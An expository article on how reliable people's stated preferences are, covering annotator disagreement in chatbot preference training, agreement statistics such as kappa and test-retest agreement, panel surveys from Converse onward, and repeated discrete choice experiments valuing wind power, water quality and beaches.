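# How Reliable Are Stated Preferences About Unfamiliar Situations? Repeated Answers and Annotator Disagreement

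## How the reliability of a stated preference is measured

A stated preference is a person's report of what they would choose, or of which option they judge better. Economists collect such reports to value goods that nobody sells, pollsters collect them on policy, and AI developers collect them in large numbers to train chatbots. All of them use preference queries, which are questions that ask someone to choose between options or rate them. A reply is reliable to the extent that the same person would give it again if asked the same question. Reliability needs particular care in unfamiliar situations, because the person has no past choices to draw on.

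*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to illustrate how two groups of users can want different things from one chatbot. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Reply A offers the support of faith, while reply B is secular and reminds the user that healing takes time. Developers ask annotators (called respondents in survey research) to compare pairs like this, and the answers become training data. Suppose six of ten annotators choose A and four choose B. What could the split mean?

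When ten annotators split six to four between two replies, perhaps six are religious and four are not, and each would answer the same way next month. Or all ten may have found the replies about equally good and picked more or less at random. Ten fair coins land six to four, in one direction or the other, about 41% of the time. One or two annotators may have misread the screen. Others may have had no view and chosen only because the form was a forced choice between "A" and "B", with no option for a tie or "don't know". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single forced choices from anonymous annotators are not enough to distinguish noise from stable differences between groups or from a hidden "no preference".

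### What training makes of the split

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for turning comparisons into a training signal. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. Developers now combine this method with others, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but comparisons remain the main tool for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

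The reward model takes in a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B rises with the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = score of A − score of B

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. The higher-scoring option has a 73% probability if the difference is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the comparisons.

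Without other information, the best fit to a six-to-four split is P = 0.6, which gives a fitted gap of d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether six believers and four unbelievers hold firm views or ten people all lean slightly towards A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The single score it produces also depends on who answered and on how the model combines the answers. Majority voting, which Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe in *Beyond Consensus* as a frequent way of settling labels, loses even more information because it records the split only as a win for A. The fitted gap would then grow without limit if nothing else restrained it.

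### Agreement with oneself and with others

Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Researchers in language technology usually call it intra-annotator agreement. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same answer to the same question. A study that repeats a question many times can also report response stability, the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who picks one patient in 8 of 10 repetitions and is therefore 80% stable. With two options, response stability cannot fall below 50%, because the more frequent answer always accounts for at least half of the answers.

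In the six-to-four case, the ten annotators form 45 pairs. Both people chose A in 15 of those pairs and B in 6, so inter-annotator agreement on this query is 21 out of 45, or 47%. Test-retest agreement might be anywhere from about 50%, if everyone is guessing, to 100%, if everyone holds a settled view. In the latter case the disagreement is persistent, meaning that the differences between people remain when each of them answers again. One round of answers is enough to calculate inter-annotator agreement but not test-retest agreement.

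High agreement of either kind does not prove that the answers measure what the researcher wanted. Annotators who always pick the longer reply will have perfect test-retest agreement and will also agree with one another. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that annotators can consistently measure the wrong thing, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in otherwise good data.

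### Correcting for luck

Two people who both answer "A" most of the time will often match by accident. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the matches that the overall frequencies of the answers would produce by luck. The commonest version for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of queries and each chooses A 70% of the time. By chance, both would choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of queries and B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

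The correction depends on how lopsided the answers are. With the same 80% agreement, kappa would be 0.60 if each annotator had chosen A half the time, but about −0.11 if each had chosen A 90% of the time, because chance agreement would then be 82%. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It makes kappa a poor measure of agreement when nearly everybody gives the same answer to nearly every question.

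Preference data are usually less lopsided than that. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of sixteen judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.41. That kappa counts as "moderate" agreement by a common convention, though James notes that not all researchers accept its thresholds.

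### Why figures from different studies do not line up

Suppose a person chooses A with probability p each time the question is asked, independently of earlier answers. Two answers match if both are A, which has probability p², or both are B, which has probability (1−p)². Test-retest agreement is therefore p² + (1−p)². For someone who picks the preferred option 86% of the time, that is 0.74 + 0.02, or about 76%. Over many repetitions, the same person's response stability would approach 86%. The two figures differ by ten points even though they describe the same level of consistency.

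| Response stability over many repetitions | Test-retest agreement on two askings |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 86% | 76% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

The conversion is exact for one person but gives only a lower bound for a group's average. If half the participants are 100% stable and half are 72% stable, average stability is again 86%, but average test-retest agreement is 80%, because the perfectly stable half raises it by more than the other half lowers it. Memory also breaks the assumption that the two answers are independent, since someone who recalls the first answer and repeats it to appear consistent will look more reliable than they are.

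Response stability is inflated when there are few repetitions. A person who answers twice by tossing a coin will give either the same answer both times (100% stable) or two different answers (50% stable), for an average of 75%. Over ten answers, the average falls to about 62%. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of repetitions.

Ties also make agreement harder to interpret. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could declare a tie. The researchers excluded one annotator who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, which raises the reported agreement somewhat. For the remaining five, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.47 with ties counted as answers. When only comparisons where both annotators picked a side were counted, their average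 kappa was 0.68. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a side, so most disagreements were about whether the difference was large enough to pick a side, which a forced choice would have hidden.

### Why answers vary

Seven things can make answers to the same query differ between people or between occasions. The examples all use the two replies to the grieving user.

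| Source | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The recorded answer is not the one the person meant | An annotator prefers B and clicks A |
| Close call | The person values the options almost equally | Both replies seem kind, and either would do |
| Non-attitude | The person holds no opinion on the matter | An annotator has never thought about how a chatbot should console anyone, and picks one to get to the next page |
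| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind | After a church funeral the annotator thinks of faith and picks A; a week later the thought of a non-believing user leads to B |
| Different reading of the criterion | People, or one person on two days, take "better" to mean different things | One annotator asks which reply is more comforting, another which is safer to send to a stranger |
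| Changed mind | The person has a new settled view | An annotator loses a parent between two sessions, finds the religious reply hollow, and from then on picks B |
| Difference in values | People want different things and go on wanting them | A believer picks A and an atheist picks B, every time |

Annotators make more careless mistakes than a low agreement figure reveals. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how one sentence relates to another, explained their labels, and later reviewed both their own work and their colleagues'. Agreement, again measured by alpha, was initially 0.35. It rose to 0.50 after the annotators checked their own labels and to 0.69 after they checked one another's. The first rise is good evidence of mistakes, but the second is harder to interpret, because removing labels that colleagues reject raises agreement whether those labels were errors or sincere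 minority views.

People also tend to repeat their answers less consistently when the first choice was close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They took the same side 74% of the time where they had first called one answer "much better" (46 comparisons), and 59% of the time where they had called it "slightly better" (29 comparisons). The groups are small, but the difference is in the direction the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, since a small gap in scores gives each answer a probability near one half of being chosen.

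The formula has no separate term for the other six sources of variation. Any of them shrinks the fitted gap between A and B, so the result looks the same as a close call. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into those in the data, the task and the annotator. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. By that distinction, the disagreement between the believer and the atheist in the table is systematic, and the stray click is random. A non-attitude could be either, depending on whether the person picks at random or has a habit, such as always taking the first option.

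### New, ambiguous and difficult

Unfamiliar questions have a reputation for producing unreliable answers, but this is probably due in part to two other properties that they often have.

A question is new to a person who has not met the situation before, so the same question can be new to a student and routine for a nurse. A question is ambiguous if its wording allows more than one reading. A question is difficult, in the sense relevant to preferences, if the person fully understands it but sees considerations that favor opposing answers.

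Unfamiliarity, ambiguity and difficulty can easily occur separately. Few people have had to plan a settlement on Mars, but most would say without hesitation that it should store its oxygen in several tanks rather than one, and they would presumably give the same answer next week. That question is unfamiliar but clear and easy. "Which of these two restaurants is better?" is ambiguous even to someone who eats at both regularly, because one may be cheaper and the other quieter. A daughter who has spent two years deciding whether her father should move into a care home may still find the question so hard that her answer changes from Monday to Thursday, even though it is familiar and clear to her.

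Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports a case of low reliability with familiar categories. One expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The reader placed the divisions similarly each time (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73) but labelled the episodes much less consistently (0.17 to 0.29). The reader had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the low agreement. The labels had no definitions, which left plenty of room to interpret them differently each time. The study covers only one reader, with three attempts at each text, so the size of the effect may well be peculiar to that person.

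Xu and Jurgens observe that the same passage can be clear under one version of a task and ambiguous under another. "Which reply would you rather receive?" specifies a point of view and "Which reply is better?" doesn't, even when the replies being compared are the same. How to handle low agreement depends on its cause. Respondents may need background information or time to think about a new question, while an ambiguous question needs rewriting. A difficult question may need no changes, and a weak preference is an accurate record of the answer. If a study's unfamiliar items are also vague and full of conflicting considerations, the study can't show which property lowered agreement.

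### How seldom researchers ask twice

Most annotation projects lack the data for such an analysis. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of research on language technology, which held more than 80,000 papers, for any that reported test-retest agreement. They found 56, fewer than 0.07%. They acknowledge that many papers in the archive involve no annotation, so the rate among relevant papers is higher by an unknown amount, but 56 is still a small number. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Where a paper gave a reason for repeating questions, it was usually quality control, and none suggested that a person's inconsistency might be informative in itself. Shvets wrote in October 2026 that researchers still measure self-agreement far less often than agreement between people.

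Even the 56 papers are hard to compare. Fifteen don't make clear how much time passed between the two askings. Most of the others repeated the items within a single session, when annotators may have remembered their earlier answers. The longest interval was a year. Two papers deliberately varied the interval, and both found that consistency fell as it grew.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which sixteen online workers labelled the same short texts twice, two weeks apart. There were 50 texts for each of four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether an expression refers to something. The workers repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time and matched one another's 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so ordinary material would probably give higher figures.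 The 74.2% is close to the result from Boerstler and colleagues, who found 86% response stability on contested choices between kidney patients, equivalent to a test-retest figure of about 76%. The comparison is rough because two of the four language tasks had three possible labels. The workers were no more consistent on the supposedly objective question of whether one sentence follows from another (72.6%) than on offensive language (74.4%).

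The same researchers proposed using the two kinds of agreement together to diagnose why answers differ. If people differ from one another but each repeats their own answer, the likely cause is a difference of perspective. If they also differ from themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. High agreement on both counts suggests a straightforward item, and agreement between people who do not agree with themselves should be rare. The logic is sound as far as it goes, but the experiment did not support it. Two trained researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their marks were not significantly related to the measured agreement. With 16 annotators and 50 items per task, the experiment could have missed a modest relation. The marks were also unreliable, as the two researchers' agreement before discussion scored between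 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task.

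## Opinion surveys that put the same question to the same people again

Since the 1940s, political scientists have run panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people more than once. Many of the answers change, and political scientists have disagreed about why since Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Converse used a panel that University of Michigan interviewers questioned in three rounds, or waves, in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The interviewers read out policy statements, for example that government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and asked people how much they agreed.

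On a typical statement, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten that coin tosses would have produced. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, reports correlations between waves of 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same order from most to least in agreement, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable, as were the votes of members of Congress. Converse guessed that eighteen in twenty members would hold their position, though he inferred this from roll calls, not from asking the same politicians twice.

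Answers also became less stable as the subject moved further from daily life. They were most stable on school desegregation and guaranteed jobs, less stable on foreign aid, and least stable on the statement about power and housing. Converse thought that most people had never considered that last question before the interview and never would again.

### A firm minority and a random majority

Converse thought that real changes of opinion did not explain why people's answers changed, because the correlation between answers was as high over four years as over two. If the answers were accurate and opinions were drifting, the changes would accumulate, and a correlation of 0.4 over each two-year gap would fall to about 0.16 over four years.

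He proposed instead that each question divided the public into people who held a firm opinion and never changed it, and people who had no opinion and answered at random. Suppose 300 people in 1,000 hold a firm opinion, and both sides of the question are equally popular. In the second wave, all 300 repeat their answer, and so do half of the other 700 by chance, so 650 people stay on the same side and 350 switch. Everyone who switches must be answering at random, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. The 650 who stay include both groups, so the same correlation for them should be 300/650, or about 0.46.

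Converse tested the model on the power and housing statement, which he expected to fit best because it was abstract and little had happened to change anyone's mind about it. The correlation between the first two waves was 0.24. He calculated that the correlation between the second and third waves should be 0.00 for switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and found 0.004 and 0.49. The actual question had five answer categories, so its figures need not match the two-answer arithmetic above. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he attributed this to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

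He concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. Answers given without such beliefs were the first to be called non-attitudes, a term that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, now apply to some chatbot ratings.

### Vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's panel and attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions. In Achen's model, everyone has a definite opinion, but vague wording and answer categories add error to each report of it. After he estimated and corrected for that error, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also found that the amount of error hardly varied with the respondents' characteristics, whereas Converse's model requires a great deal of randomness in some people's answers and none in others'.

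The power and housing statement shows how this could happen. Someone who wants private electricity companies and public housing has two settled opinions but can't express both clearly in a single answer. They might answer about electricity in 1956 and about housing in 1958. The least familiar question in the set was also ambiguous, so we can't attribute its low stability to unfamiliarity alone.

Converse had anticipated the complaint and argued that a question cannot be called unreliable in itself if some people answer it with perfect consistency. He also found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on that issue, with a stability that began to approach that of party loyalty.

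### What a third wave adds

Two waves of a survey are not enough to separate random error from real change. If the answers correlate at 0.60, the differences between waves could be due entirely to changed opinions or entirely to random error. The sociologist David Heise showed in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969) that a third wave can separate them, because real change accumulates over time and random error does not.

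In this method, reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. Stability is the correlation between people's true opinions in two waves, which is a different quantity from the response stability of one person's repeated answers. Write r12 for the correlation between the answers in waves 1 and 2, and so on. Then:

r12 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to 2

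r23 = reliability × stability from wave 2 to 3

r13 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to 2 × stability from wave 2 to 3

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

reliability = (r12 × r23) / r13

stability from wave 1 to 2 = r13 / r23

Suppose r12 and r23 are both 0.60 and r13 is 0.54. Reliability is 0.36/0.54, or 0.67, and stability is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. Error therefore accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, and opinions changed only a little.

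The formulas assume that the question is equally reliable in every wave, and that errors are unrelated to one another and to the person's true opinion. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it violates the second assumption. The formulas also assume that the opinion in wave 1 affects the opinion in wave 3 only through the opinion in wave 2. This assumption fails when someone briefly adopts a new view and then returns to the old one. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias the estimates badly, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. Interviews can also change later answers, as Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) found in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* for at least some questions in a large US survey.

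Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, estimated the reliability of that survey's main questions. Questions of fact generally did better than questions of opinion. Of 293 questions, 62 scored above 0.85 and another 71 between 0.70 and 0.85, which leaves more than half below 0.70. Fifteen scored below 0.40, and most of these were about discrimination and racial stereotypes. Those subjects are not new to Americans, so a question can be unreliable even when its subject is familiar.

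### Why the correlations fit both sides

Converse's central finding was that the correlations were equal across all pairs of waves. If all three correlations are 0.30, Heise's formulas give a reliability of 0.30 and a stability of 1.00, which matches Achen's conclusion that opinions never changed and the questions were noisy. But Converse's 300 firm believers and 700 guessers also produce a correlation of 0.30 between every pair of waves.

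In a two-answer version of Achen's account, everyone has a preferred side and picks it 77% of the time, and both sides are again equally popular. As in Converse's version, 65% of people then give the same answer twice. Converse's special test does not separate the two accounts either, because both predict a correlation of zero for the switchers and 0.46 for the others. Any mixture of firm, leaning and undecided people with the same test-retest agreement gives the same results for three waves, as long as the two sides are balanced. The two accounts predict different results only when people answer more than three times.

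| Times asked | Share giving the same answer every time, if 30% are firm and 70% guess | Share giving the same answer every time, if everyone picks their own side 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 10 | 30% | 8% |

Converse considered whether his "random" respondents might be people torn exactly 50–50. He dismissed the idea as absurd because it required one class of people with firm views and another in perfect conflict, with nobody in between. But in this simplified case, the three-wave data would look the same even if many people were in between.

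Evidence other than the correlations is more useful. If people answer at random on one issue, that answer should be unrelated to their other opinions. Smith describes a 1979 test in which Robert Erikson found that the association between issues averaged 0.60 among people who kept their side and 0.29 among people who switched. Erikson therefore rejected the literal form of Converse's model. Smith then looked separately at the power and housing statement, the only one that Converse said fitted the model perfectly. Its association with the other domestic issues was above 0.4 among people who kept their side and about 0.1 among those who switched. Converse was probably close to right about that statement but wrong to suppose that the others worked in much the same way.

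### Averaging many questions

If each answer is a true opinion plus random error, averaging several answers should cancel much of the error. If one question has a reliability of 0.40, the average of k similar questions has a reliability of 0.40k / (1 + 0.40(k − 1)), which is 0.77 for five questions and 0.87 for ten. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder applied this reasoning in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) by averaging answers to many survey questions within a broad area, such as economic policy. Opinions looked far more stable this way than when measured one question at a time.

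This is good evidence that most people have a lasting general outlook, but weaker evidence that they have an opinion on each question. For example, suppose each person has firm views on three questions in ten, all leaning the same way, and tosses a coin for the other seven, with the three varying from person to person. The correlation between waves is then 0.30 for a single question but 0.56 for the ten-question average, even though most of the individual answers are non-attitudes. Averaging also doesn't show whether the error comes from the respondents or the questions. In slides on the method, Ansolabehere lists inattentive respondents, vague concepts and confusing wording as sources of error.

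### Answers drawn from competing considerations

By the 1990s both explanations looked incomplete. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, pointed out that "measurement error" often made up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody had explained what it consisted of. The 1980 US election panel asked people the same questions about Russia and government services twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

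Their own theory is that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, where a consideration is any reason for taking one side over the other. People answer by averaging whichever considerations are on their mind at that moment. What comes to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what they have thought about recently. In the terms used earlier, the answer is a constructed preference. Someone whose considerations are 80% liberal, and who answers from a single one of them, will give the liberal answer 80% of the time. That person has a lasting tendency, as Achen thought, but would give the same answer twice only 68% of the time.

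Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who in May wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. The theory also explains why the order of questions affects answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so when they were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

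To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a survey that questioned people twice, a month apart, and recorded their thoughts about three issues. Some respondents explained their answer just after giving it. Among those whose remarks all supported one side across both interviews, 87% to 96% gave the same answer twice, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, 50% to 59% did, though there were at most eleven such people per issue. The method itself produces part of this difference, since anyone who changes sides and justifies both answers will make opposing remarks.

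Other respondents described their thoughts before answering, which avoids that problem. The gap was smaller for them, at 73% to 88% for one-sided remarks and 54% to 63% for balanced ones. However, remarks from a single interview barely predicted who would change their answer, so a researcher who asks once and records the person's reasons will usually fail to spot an unstable answer.

The newest study in the dispute, Jenke and King's *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), casts some doubt on all three accounts. Across 53 online surveys, 23.0% of people changed their answer when they were asked the same two-option question again a few questions later. That is 77% test-retest agreement, close to the figures given earlier for kidney patients and text labels. Improving the wording made no significant difference in four experiments. Neither did asking an identical question before it both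 times, which should have brought similar considerations to mind. Jenke and King conclude that much of the inconsistency is randomness inherent in human decisions. In eight further experiments, they told people how likely each option was to be the better one, and about half still did not always choose the likelier one.

The wording result is a reason not to expect too much from better questions. The study is a weaker test of Converse, because most of its questions compared invented candidates or policies with randomly assigned features, and few people could have had a settled opinion about such a choice. Some of those who split their choices in the later experiments may also have been deliberately spreading their risk.

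### What a "don't know" option changes

If many answers are non-attitudes, the obvious remedy is to let people say they don't know. In experiments that Smith reviews, offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of people who gave that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when the option wasn't offered, and 22.4% did when it was. This suggests that, without the option, roughly one person in six stated a position but would have said "don't know" if offered the choice.

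People will also give opinions on things they cannot know about. Between 26% and 31% of a national sample took a position on two very obscure laws, and 33% of a sample in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on a law that did not exist. Many of these answers were not random. Respondents guessed from the Monetary Control Act's name that it would curb inflation and supported it for that reason, but it dealt with bank regulation. Someone who makes the same guess next year will give the same answer, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding.

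Letting people say they have no opinion does not remove every non-attitude. Converse's interviewers told people that not everyone was expected to have an opinion on everything. After reading out each statement, they asked whether the person had an opinion on it, and only then which side the person took. The unstable answers came from people who had said they had an opinion.

Converse's model counted people as having non-attitudes whether they had no opinion or answered that they were unsure or that it depended. In the 1960 wave, 53% of those who took no side had no opinion, and 41% were unsure or said it depended. The two groups were quite different. On power and housing in 1958, 23% of the undecided had been to college, compared with 4% of those with no opinion. A single "don't know" button would also combine people who see merit in both sides with people who have never thought about the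 question.

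## Stated choices about unfamiliar goods

Economists often want to know how much something is worth to people in money, for instance whether households would pay enough to justify building wind turbines farther from villages. For most goods, they can estimate this from prices and sales, but landscapes and cleaner rivers aren't sold on a market. Economists therefore describe such goods in a survey, attach prices to them and ask people to choose.

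In a discrete choice experiment, the researcher describes a good by its attributes, such as the height of turbines, their distance from homes, and a cost, and combines these in different ways to make options. Each person chooses from several sets of options, which usually include one that keeps things as they are for free. The choices show how much weight people give to each attribute, and so how much they would pay for more of it. Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley (2016), in *A systematic review of the reliability and validity of discrete choice experiments*, describe having a separate value for each attribute as a main advantage over older surveys, which usually asked for one price for the whole good. Governments may also reuse the values years later, which makes sense only if people would still give similar answers.

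### The same choices months later

For *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) interviewed 355 adults by telephone in central Germany and asked 172 of them the same five questions again eleven months later. Each question offered three programmes for developing wind power. Programme A allowed large wind farms with 200-metre turbines 750 metres from homes, at no extra cost. Programmes B and C restricted the turbines and added €1 to €6 a month to electricity bills. The programmes also differed in how many red kites (a bird of prey) the region would lose.

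People made the same choice 59% of the time. Guessing with equal probability among the three options would give 33%, and kappa was 0.38. One person in five repeated all five choices, and 6% repeated none. Only 0.4% of people would repeat all five by guessing. A quarter of the people said their finances had changed in the meantime, and 58% had dealt with the subject of wind power, but neither was noticeably related to how many choices they repeated.

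Preferences can stay the same even when people repeat only 59% of their choices. A person who picks a favourite option 75% of the time, and each of the other two 12.5% of the time, will also repeat 59% of choices. Some changes were small, from one paid programme to the other. Others were switches between paying and not paying. Liebe and colleagues describe these as rare, but they counted them in 25% of choices, which is 60% of all the changes.

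Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked 1,000 people in German-speaking Switzerland about removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from water, in return for a higher water bill. They repeated the survey after six months and two years. Each of the six questions offered two policies and the option of no change. Among the 131 people who answered all three surveys, 63% of choices were the same after six months and 59% after two years. The researchers also repeated one question within the first survey, and 20% of the 250 people who saw it twice changed their answer. Since 37% of choices changed over six months, roughly half of that inconsistency can arise within minutes.

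Consistency was higher for a familiar good. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen choose between bags of apples twelve times, and again two weeks later. After each session, a draw selected one of the twelve choices, and people paid for the apples they had picked with a voucher. People repeated 79% of their choices (kappa 0.62).

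Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh set a harder task in *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*. They asked visitors to a New Zealand peninsula to rank six possible futures for a beach. These futures combined sea walls or restored dunes, housing on the headland and higher taxes. The table adds three health care retests that Liebe and colleagues summarise.

| Good | People retested | Interval | Options | Same answer | Even guessing |
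|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 172 | 11 months | 3 | 59% | 33% |
| Water pollutants | 131 | 6 months; 24 months | 3 | 63%; 59% | 33% |
| Beaches | at least 387 | 3 months; 6 months | 6, ranked | 29%; 26% | 17% |
| Apples | 25 | 2 weeks | 3 | 79% | 33% |
| Treatment of knee injuries | most of 585 | 2 weeks | 2 | 86% | 50% |
| Social care for older people | 47 | 11 to 60 days | 2 | 82% | 50% |
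| Arthritis medicine | 145 | up to 4 months | 2 | 76% | 50% |

These figures may be too high for the general public. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Rigby and colleagues, 2015) found that people who agreed to a retest had been more consistent in the first survey. In Switzerland, only 30% of the original sample came back after six months and 25% after two years.

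Rakotonarivo and colleagues looked for every test of reliability or validity in environmental choice experiments published between 2003 and early 2016, and found 107 articles that met their criteria. In 39 of 87 reliability comparisons (45%), the two sets of results differed significantly. Most of the comparisons changed something about the survey, such as the background story, the attributes or the time allowed for thinking, so the 45% is mainly evidence that modest changes in a survey's design often change its results. It is not the failure rate of retests, which were a small minority of the comparisons. The reviewers ask for more retests.

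### Separating noise from changed preferences

Economists analyse these choices with a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. An option's value is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. For two options, the Bradley-Terry formula still applies, except that the gap d is now:

d = scale × (value of A − value of B)

The scale parameter describes how closely people's choices follow the value they place on each option. When it is large, people nearly always pick the option they value more, and when it is near zero, they are close to guessing. Halving the scale is equivalent to doubling the spread of the random error in their judgements.

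Researchers can estimate only the product of the scale and each weight from choices, not the two separately. Noisier answers in a retest lower the scale, so every estimated weight shrinks by the same factor. The ratios between weights stay the same, and so does willingness to pay, which is the weight on an attribute divided by the weight on money. If people instead come to care less about one attribute, its weight falls relative to the others.

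Suppose a wind farm has only two attributes, its distance from homes and its monthly cost. In the first survey, an extra kilometre has an estimated weight of 2 and an extra euro a weight of −1, so people would pay €2 a month for each extra kilometre. In one possible retest, preferences are the same but the scale has halved, while in another the scale is the same but distance matters less.

| | Weight per km | Weight per € | Would pay per km | Choose 1 km farther for €1 | Choose 1 km farther for €2 |
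|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 2.0 | −1.0 | €2.00 | 73% | 50% |
| Retest with noisier answers | 1.0 | −0.5 | €2.00 | 62% | 50% |
| Retest with changed preferences | 1.5 | −1.0 | €1.50 | 62% | 38% |

Support for the €1 surcharge falls from 73% to 62% in both retests, so the researcher needs the €2 question to tell them apart. Noise pulls every answer towards 50%, so it leaves support for the €2 surcharge at 50%, where it started. A change in preferences lowers that support to 38%.

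Researchers fit a separate model to each survey, then fit one model to both, keeping the weights the same but letting the scale differ between surveys. If the joint model fits significantly worse, the weights have changed by more than a common factor.

Liebe and colleagues found such a change in the wind power weights, but only one of eight willingness-to-pay estimates differed significantly. That estimate, the value of moving turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away, fell from €1.90 to €0.93 a month. They also estimated that the scale was 8% higher in the retest, and interpreted this as a small learning effect. The evidence for this is poor, because letting the scale differ improved the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −1444.31 to −1444.13, which is far from significant.

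In Switzerland, neither the scale nor the weights changed significantly over two years, but the amounts people would pay did. Among the 131 people who took part every time, the value of a nationwide clean-up fell by a quarter in the first six months, from 103 to 77 francs a year. Among all 304 people who took the first retest, including those 131, it rose by a third. Because the direction of the change depends on who is in the sample, these estimates are weak evidence that preferences moved either way.

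Matthews and colleagues found that the weights for New Zealand's beaches changed even after they allowed for differences in scale. In every survey, though, people preferred restored dunes to sea walls and disliked new housing on the headland. Mørkbak and Olsen found no significant change in weights or scale for apples, but with 25 people they could have missed large changes.

All of these tests compare averages. If half the respondents come to care more about distance and the other half less, the average weight on distance can stay the same while many individuals change their answers. Stable average weights are enough for a cost-benefit analysis, but they don't show that each person has a stable preference.

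### Do people discover preferences or construct them?

Economists and psychologists have different explanations for why people's early choices about unfamiliar goods are inconsistent. In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have underlying preferences but respond impulsively to unfamiliar decisions. Their choices become less random as they learn how the task works and what they want. Plott thought this learning required repetition, feedback on the consequences and a belief that those consequences were real.

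The rival view is that people often construct their preferences about unfamiliar matters when asked, so irrelevant details such as the order of the options can affect their answers. Matthews and colleagues point out that a preference formed this way need not become more stable when the question is repeated, especially if the person has forgotten their first answer.

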